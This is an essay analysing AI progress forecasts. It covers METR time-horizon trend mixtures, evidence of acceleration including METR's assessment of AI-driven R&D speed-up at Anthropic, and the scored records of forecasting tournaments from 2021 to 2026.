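A forecaster who doesn't know which rule is right can give each one a probability. In January 2026, for example, a forecaster might give 20% to the damped trend, 40% to the seven-month trend and 20% to each of the two faster ones. Equal probabilities would put half the weight on the two faster trends, which are similar enough to be nearly a single hypothesis.

Each rule could also be right about the rate and still miss, so suppose the true value falls within a factor of two of a rule's forecast about two times in three. The chance that the horizon exceeds 24 hours at the end of 2026 is then:

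| Rule | Weight | Chance of exceeding 24 h under this rule | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 7 months | 40% | 34% | 14% |
| 4 months | 20% | 84% | 17% |
| 3.6 months | 20% | 91% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | | 51% |

The median of the mixture is about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a value below about 10.5 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 59. No single rule gives so wide a range, because most of the uncertainty is about which rule applies. A forecaster who relies on one rule and picks the wrong one will therefore also be overconfident.

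The weights are a matter of judgment, but new measurements can change them. The forecaster multiplies each rule's weight by the probability that the rule assigned to the new result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. By the time Opus 4.6 came out, the four rules implied horizons of between 6 and 8 hours. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was surprising under all four rules, and only slightly less so under the faster ones. If the measurement could also easily be off by a factor of two, the combined weight of the two fast rules rises only from 40% to 46%.

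The result has a much larger effect on the forecast's starting level. If the forecaster restarts from 12 hours in February, the year-end forecasts become 22, 34, 74 and 91 hours. Restarting treats the whole jump as permanent, as the random walk model does, and carries any error in the latest measurement into the forecast. At a 3.6-month doubling time, starting from the low end of Opus 4.6's interval gives 40 hours, and starting from the high end gives about 500.

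### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, faced this choice on 14 January 2026 when forecasting the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explained how Cotra had arrived at the forecast and why it already looked much too low.

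The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent trend might be faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours. The mixture above has the same median but a much wider range. The three fastest rules, restarted from Opus 4.6, give 34, 74 and 91 hours, and the last two are far above Cotra's 80th percentile.

After Opus 4.6, the January median could be right only if the horizon doubled once in the remaining ten months, which would be slower than any rate METR had estimated. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, reaching 24 hours would still take a doubling roughly every five months, and the January forecast would look reasonable.

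Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either, and relied partly on evidence other than the curve. METR's tasks included 19 that it thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though these projects had very precise specifications. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still measurable.

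That guess is higher than any of the constant-rate forecasts, even those restarted from 12 hours, so it implies either further acceleration or that the measured horizon was too low. Cotra also gave a reason to doubt whether very long horizons mean much. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep going on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project.

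### Other measures of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early data on four measures of AI capability. The curves included a straight line, several that bend upwards and one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following months, added one more data point and repeated the test. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit noise.

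Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The most accurate method overall used two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also did well, so the test could not show whether progress had moved to a new steady rate or was still accelerating.

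The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on that kind of work. The data also included only one year from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

An overall trend can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this for the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. If both companies keep growing at these rates, total growth will level off near tenfold a year, and a forecaster who extrapolated the acceleration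 would overshoot.

A similar argument applies to capabilities. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If the pace of the whole industry had doubled both times, it would now be four times the original, and it is not. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI. In that case, a forecaster should expect Anthropic's new rate to last but has no reason to expect another speedup.

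The sharpest acceleration is in pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures the error in its predictions. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

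gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for at least part of this. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, OpenAI's March 2026 model combined two years of accumulated research, and later models could use computing power that had built up in the meantime. The fast decline would then end once OpenAI had caught up. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact, but it fits the date of the change well.

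Loss is also not the same as capability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that the curve doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but the Capabilities Index and the MCI, an index that METR uses, did not break from theirs. To explain this difference, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, a sevenfold change in the loss trend does not justify multiplying a forecast of capabilities by anything like seven.

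### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence for continuing acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If it was, that would be a reason to expect progress to keep accelerating, because each better model would help build the next one sooner.

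Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

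*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

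Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published points and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits them quite well. A trend fitted across such a jump would in effect repeat it every year, when a forecaster should count it only once.

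The assessment had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74.) They had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

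They then brought their forecasts forward sharply. They now think AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

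Most of the revision doesn't depend on further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues project the automated researcher for July or September 2027 by continuing the recent rate in a straight line. Their full model, in which better AI speeds up research, gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. Part of that difference comes from a higher assumed starting level. Extrapolating the speed-up employees report in their own work gives mid-2028.

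The 1.7 is much less certain than the forecasts built on it might suggest. If the true overall figure is 1.4, as in METR's estimate for all developers, and AI accounts for 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.2 and 2.4. The 4% is still useful for judging the group's model, which gave a low probability to a result that METR now considers likely. But nobody has observed the outcome directly, so this miss is weaker evidence than a missed forecast of a published benchmark score would be.

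### Long tasks, human times and judgment

The trend in time horizons increasingly depends on tasks that nobody has timed humans doing. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. If those estimates are too high, recent models have shorter horizons than METR reports, and progress has accelerated less than it appears to have. If they are too low, progress has been faster than reported.

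Errors that affect all tasks equally are less of a problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Depending on the assumptions, the horizons could be higher or lower by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon doubles, the line on a logarithmic graph moves up without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had tended to give the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data.

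A forecaster can therefore trust the long-run doubling time more than the horizon of any one model. The recent doubling time is less reliable because it depends on the few longest tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming harder.

A longer horizon is also weak evidence of how well models do work that a computer cannot grade. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging which tests or research directions are worth pursuing is a large part of AI research, so poor judgment could limit how much AI speeds up its own development. But results from two kinds of task at one point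 in time can't show how fast models' judgment is improving, and it may be improving quickly from a low level.

Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

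Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The companies' figures correspond to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap exists because the 26.7 hours is for the best model from any company. When the same models were compared, the extrapolated horizons were still 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones.

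Shorter time horizons do not necessarily grow more slowly. METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including tasks that involve using a computer by sight, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company are not conclusive, but a forecaster predicting performance on real projects should give the faster doubling times less weight than one predicting METR's next measurement.

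## The tournaments of 2021 and 2022, scored

People who argue that cautious forecasters underrate AI often cite a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up in August 2021. Steinhardt asked for predictions of the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school math competition problems that the group had created. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9% of them.

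Between 60 and 70 forecasters gave probability distributions through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
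| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any system would pass even 20% on MATH. They still did better than a forecast of no change, which would have been 6.9% for MATH and 44% for MMLU. They overestimated performance on altered images.

The MATH forecast of 12.7% was far too low because Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The day before, the best score was still about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high. Nobody outside Google could have known when the paper would come out, but the forecasters were wrong to give almost no probability to a jump of that size.

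Timing doesn't explain why the forecasters' later predictions were also too low. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but the score came within two points of their 2025 figure three years early. Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the best score achieved before 2025 in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which resolved at 94.8%.

Perhaps the forecasters weren't trying very hard for $20, and Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, a contestant who later helped write *AI 2027*, thought that without the limit his MMLU interval might have included the result, but he was fairly sure that 50.3% on MATH would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, whose software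 had no such limit. Samotsvety put only about a 25% chance on AI scoring above 50.3% on MATH in 2026, the score it reached in 2022.

AI researchers probably wouldn't have done better. Steinhardt had been surprised by how high Hypermind's 2025 forecast for MATH was, and he believed most colleagues expected even slower progress.

### A second round, for June 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June, and both results landed near the middle of his distributions. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) rates the Metaculus crowd's forecasts as about equally good and Hypermind's as the worst. The MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's distribution.

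The forecasters could have avoided part of that error. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU a year ahead was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing systems, Minerva and Chinchilla, should already give 74.2%.

Forecasters now also had two scores for each benchmark, enough for a crude trend. The first scores were 44% on MMLU in September 2020 and 6.9% on MATH in March 2021. Extending the change from those scores to June 2022 for another year gives these forecasts (the log-odds row treats 25% on MMLU as zero, to allow for guessing):

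| Forecast for June 2023 | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| Straight line | 81% | 83% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 80% | 88% |
| Result | 86.4% | 69.6% |

On MMLU, extending either trend would have given a forecast that was too low, but closer than both the no-change forecast and Hypermind's 72.5%. On MATH, the two trends would have been 14 and 18 points too high, hardly better than the 19-point error from assuming no change, because extending them meant treating Minerva's large gain as a normal year's progress.

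*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites these results as evidence that superforecasters kept underestimating progress after machine-learning researchers had improved. The Hypermind results are weak evidence for this because anyone could sign up there. A contestant who forecast on both platforms thought Hypermind's traders were less informed than those in the larger 2022 tournament, which did recruit superforecasters.

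### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other accounts reverse the two figures, but the difference is too small to affect the results.

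*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined a group made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that for more distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

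By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress. (QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
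| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, these figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. For a well-calibrated forecaster, they would average about 50% over many questions. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster's average would be as low as the superforecasters' only about once in a thousand tries, and as low as the experts' about once in 25.

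But the outcomes weren't independent, because better language models drove all four. If they count as a single surprise, a calibrated forecaster would miss as badly as the superforecasters' average about one time in ten. The truth is somewhere between one surprise and four independent ones. Both groups forecast too low, and the superforecasters did clearly worse.

Over all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, so the superforecasters did have general forecasting skill, but it didn't prevent their errors on AI. Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting too much progress.

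### The tournament against two simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, no change and trend extrapolation. Across all topics, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

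That result doesn't support forecasting no change in AI, because of the mix of questions. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that moved slowly along existing trends. A no-change rule does well on whether a rare disaster will happen within two years. When a quantity barely moves, both rules give nearly the same forecast, so such questions are little help in judging which is better.

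The institute's summary gives this comparison only for all topics together, but a rough calculation for MATH shows how different AI could be. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%. Since they gave the actual outcome a probability of 21.4%, the score that settled the question was probably in the high 80s. (The 94.8% on Metaculus was for a deadline at the end of the year.)

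A no-change forecast made after Minerva would have been 50.3%, nearly 40 points too low. The experts' median was less than 10 points too low. Extending the log-odds trend from MATH's first score through Minerva's gives about 98% for mid-2024, roughly 10 points too high. On this question, the experts' median and the trend were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the no-change forecast.

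The tournament's overall result therefore supports using trend extrapolation as the standard human forecasters should have to beat. It does not support no-change forecasts of AI benchmarks, because the no-change rule does well mainly when things don't change much in two years, and these benchmarks did.

### The odds of an Olympiad gold medal

A mechanical rule was harder to apply to the Olympiad question because there was no series of scores to extend. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), which describes his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. They had argued in late 2021 about whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI system built before the contest would win gold within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which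 Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano accepted that the event had happened. The forecasts made in 2022 then score as follows, with lower Brier scores and less negative logarithmic scores being better:

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
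| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −2.53 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −1.83 |

All four score worse than a forecaster who shrugged and said 50%.

Christiano had agreed beforehand that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI system won a gold medal. A bit is a factor of two in probability, and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast was twice Christiano's 8%. If no system had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% he gave that outcome was not much more than Yudkowsky's 84%. Someone who had trusted the two equally could now give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight, but Christiano thought even that might be too much. Neither had studied the question carefully, and readers of the post objected that the two had spent only a few hours on it.

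Some people gave higher odds at the time. One reader put the chance at 30%, calling it an intuition. Another bet against gold in a play-money market on Manifold, moving the price from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% would have earned a Brier score of 0.36, far better than anyone in the table. But a single trader could move the price by 18 points, so it was hardly the settled view of a crowd. After Minerva's result, forecasters on Metaculus moved their estimate for the first gold medal from about ten years away to about seven, which was still roughly four years too late.

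Christiano's reasoning holds up better than his 8% forecast for gold. He first gave AI a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem. He went up to 8% for gold because a medal doesn't always require solving that problem, and because one set of problems in four years of contests might happen to suit machines. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought the increase was too small. In the 2015 contest, for instance, a specialised program might have solved five problems without being able to solve the sixth.

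Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems the systems solved in the 2025 contest were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A harder set of problems might have delayed the medal by a year, and then all four forecasters would have scored well. This makes the result weaker evidence about progress during 2025. But it does little to defend the 2.3% forecast, because anyone could have known in 2022 that the difficulty of the problems varies.

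### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy had commissioned another set of forecasts in 2019. Metaculus users answered 111 questions about AI, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and could win prize money. Sixty-nine of the questions had resolved by June 2023, and Javier Prieto analysed them for Open Philanthropy.

Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias, with the true values spread evenly over the forecast distributions. But this balance came from errors in opposite directions:

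| Type of question | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | too little progress |
| Computing power, such as chip performance per dollar | too much progress |
| Number of new papers in fields of machine learning | too much progress |
| Economic measures, such as technology companies' market value | slightly too much, but consistent with no bias |

These forecasters therefore did not generally forecast too low. When they were too optimistic, they were often far off, with the true value more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus had also found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

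Prieto was wary of concluding that AI capabilities advance quickly while everything else lags. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes lack the chips used for AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Overestimates of these quantities are weak evidence about forecasts of AI itself. The benchmark result is more relevant, and it agrees with the other two contests. However, most of the questions had deadlines before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they cover much the same burst of progress.

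The forecasts weren't very informative either. Metaculus used a version of the logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. These forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, considered the comparison a little unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. However, Prieto found that questions with longer waits did not have worse scores within the tournament.

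### Why the benchmark forecasts were low

Relying on base rates doesn't explain the first MATH forecasts well. The obvious reference class was earlier benchmarks on which AI had started badly. On one of these, a language test called LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, a rise almost identical to the later one on MATH. One case doesn't establish a base rate, but it should have kept forecasters from treating a score above 20% as nearly impossible. A proper count of past benchmarks would probably have led to higher forecasts with wider ranges.

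Forecasters could also have extrapolated a published trend, but it would have led them to expect slower progress than occurred. Planned Obsolescence quotes the paper that introduced MATH, which reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got bigger and that, if this continued, substantial progress would need new algorithms as well as larger scale. That trend held fixed some of the things that Minerva changed. Minerva combined a large model with extra training on mathematical text and better ways of getting it to reason.

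Unfamiliarity with the field explains more of the errors in 2022. In the first stage of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva reached 50% around the time those forecasts were due. The experts' early forecasts were much higher, perhaps simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages, but not by enough.

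*AI forecasting two years in* quotes a participant who took the first results of Steinhardt's contest, 50.3% against a forecast of 12.7%, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The group's final forecasts were still low, so knowing about an earlier miss evidently wasn't enough to correct for it. By then, however, expertise seemed to help. Steinhardt suggests that the experts who were so pessimistic in 2021 were chatting in hallways, whereas the later ones wrote down numbers and had some money at stake.

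Steinhardt's July 2022 rationale used a better method. Steinhardt examined the overall trend on MATH, then listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how many points each might add. A total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, but the actual gain was about 18 or 19. Steinhardt had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data, and had assumed that only some of the listed improvements would happen, when most of them did. An estimate based on known improvements will tend to be too low because it omits those that nobody has thought of. Steinhardt's lesson was to leave room for an "other" category.

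How the questions were presented may also have mattered. The contestant who had used both platforms recalled that Hypermind displayed the current score beside each question, which probably drew less informed forecasters towards that score. If so, some of them forecast almost no change without having decided to.

The clearest case of neglecting a trend is a tournament forecast that hasn't resolved yet. Planned Obsolescence reports that superforecasters and experts both expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. If costs only doubled every year to reach $180 million in 2030, the most expensive run in 2022 would have cost about $700,000. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth Epoch AI has measured, it would have cost about $8,000. By 2023, Anthropic alone was spending $433 million a year on computing.

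The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussions, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The change made the experts' forecast on this question worse. One reader of the Planned Obsolescence article suspected that people in forecasting tournaments learn to defer to superforecasters, who usually deserve it.

Discussion had less effect on the larger disagreements. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of debate barely moved either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Only nine of those experts specialised in AI, so another handful of people could easily have given a different median. An Epoch AI model that did extend past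 trends in computing and algorithms gave 2036 for transformative AI, a similar but not identical milestone, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI did not present that date as its staff's overall view.

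## Forecasts made for 2025 and 2026, scored so far

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI forecasting knew that the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022 had mostly been too low. The website AI Digest then ran a survey for 2025, and its median benchmark forecasts were much more accurate, some too high and others too low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which recruits more senior people, has done worse. Its forecasts were far too low on the benchmarks where results have already exceeded them.

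### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Half of the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% thought they would by 2040. About three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less.

They forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong human solution. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI gives these results:

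| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

All five median forecasts were closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been, though the margin on SWE-bench Verified was small if the starting point is o3's 72%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, or about eight tasks, on Cybench.

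The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, but this is less impressive than it looks, because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score. People who forecast afterwards overreacted slightly to o3, and their median was about 10% too high. Epoch AI's reviewer also overreacted, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

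These respondents were not the people who had forecast in 2021 and 2022, so their results don't show that anyone learned from the earlier misses. Their results also can't be credited to a belief that human-level AI was near, because respondents who expected it by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Their average score was slightly worse, but chance could easily explain the difference.

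### Who extrapolated

A few dozen respondents explained their reasoning. On Cybench, where the median forecast was far too low, many had not extended the existing trend. They wrote that the tasks looked hard but did not explain how they got from that to a number. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The RE-Bench result was between 0.9 and 1.2. People who forecast a score in that range relied more on past rates of improvement than the others did. Those who predicted lower scores mostly gave no real argument, and one called the forecast a naive guess. Some who predicted higher scores gave figures above 1.82, roughly the highest achievable score.

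For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that benchmark scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they reach the steep part of the curve. This base-rate argument, which used earlier benchmarks as the reference class, led to forecasts that were too high, but not by much. The best score passed 90% in April 2026, less than four months after the survey's deadline.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which contained the true value slightly less than 80% of the time across all questions. The intervals contained the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench, and 58% on AI companies' revenue. So these forecasters were only slightly overconfident overall, but many underestimated how fast revenue might grow.

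### Risk ratings and biological risk

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI did so in all three areas where the question could be resolved:

| OpenAI's rating of its models | Median probability of a rise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | rose |
| Acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | rose |
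| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | rose |

The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the last row. A model would qualify as high risk if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that new kinds of threat were beyond current models, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But these forecasters also expected models to give novices little help, and that was enough to make the forecast wrong.

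Biology experts made a similar error in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk. The experts and a group of superforecasters estimated when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts typically gave a date years in the future, although an AI system had already matched the virologists.

The experts didn't know what existing systems could do, which is a different error from misjudging the speed of progress. Even a forecast of no change from the true level would have been more accurate than theirs. Some of the superforecasters' low MATH forecasts in 2022 may have had the same cause.

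### Revenue

The AI Digest respondents did worst on the companies' combined revenue. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated, as the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold from the figure respondents saw. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from revenue growing 4.8-fold, faster than many respondents had extrapolated.

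Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher, came third in the survey and made the same mistake. Cotra reported on Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath but far too low for revenue, at about $17 billion. Forecasters are usually criticized for the opposite, underestimating AI's test scores and overestimating its usefulness.

Revenue forecasts for 2026 were higher, but several have already proved too low or nearly so. The table combines forecasts that Cotra and Todd reported:

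| Forecaster | Forecast of annualised revenue | Known by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $110 billion in December 2026 | $100 billion by July without xAI |
| Todd | Leading AI companies: $225 billion at the end of 2026 | not yet settled |

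The superforecasters' $90 billion is about three times the 2025 total, and Cotra's $110 billion is about 3.6 times that total. Another year of 4.8-fold growth would give $146 billion, so both forecasts implied that growth would slow. Expecting a slowdown is usually sensible after an exceptional year, but it was wrong here. Todd's forecast requires more than sevenfold growth, and Todd thinks it may be too high. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster technical progress than occurred, was too low on revenue.

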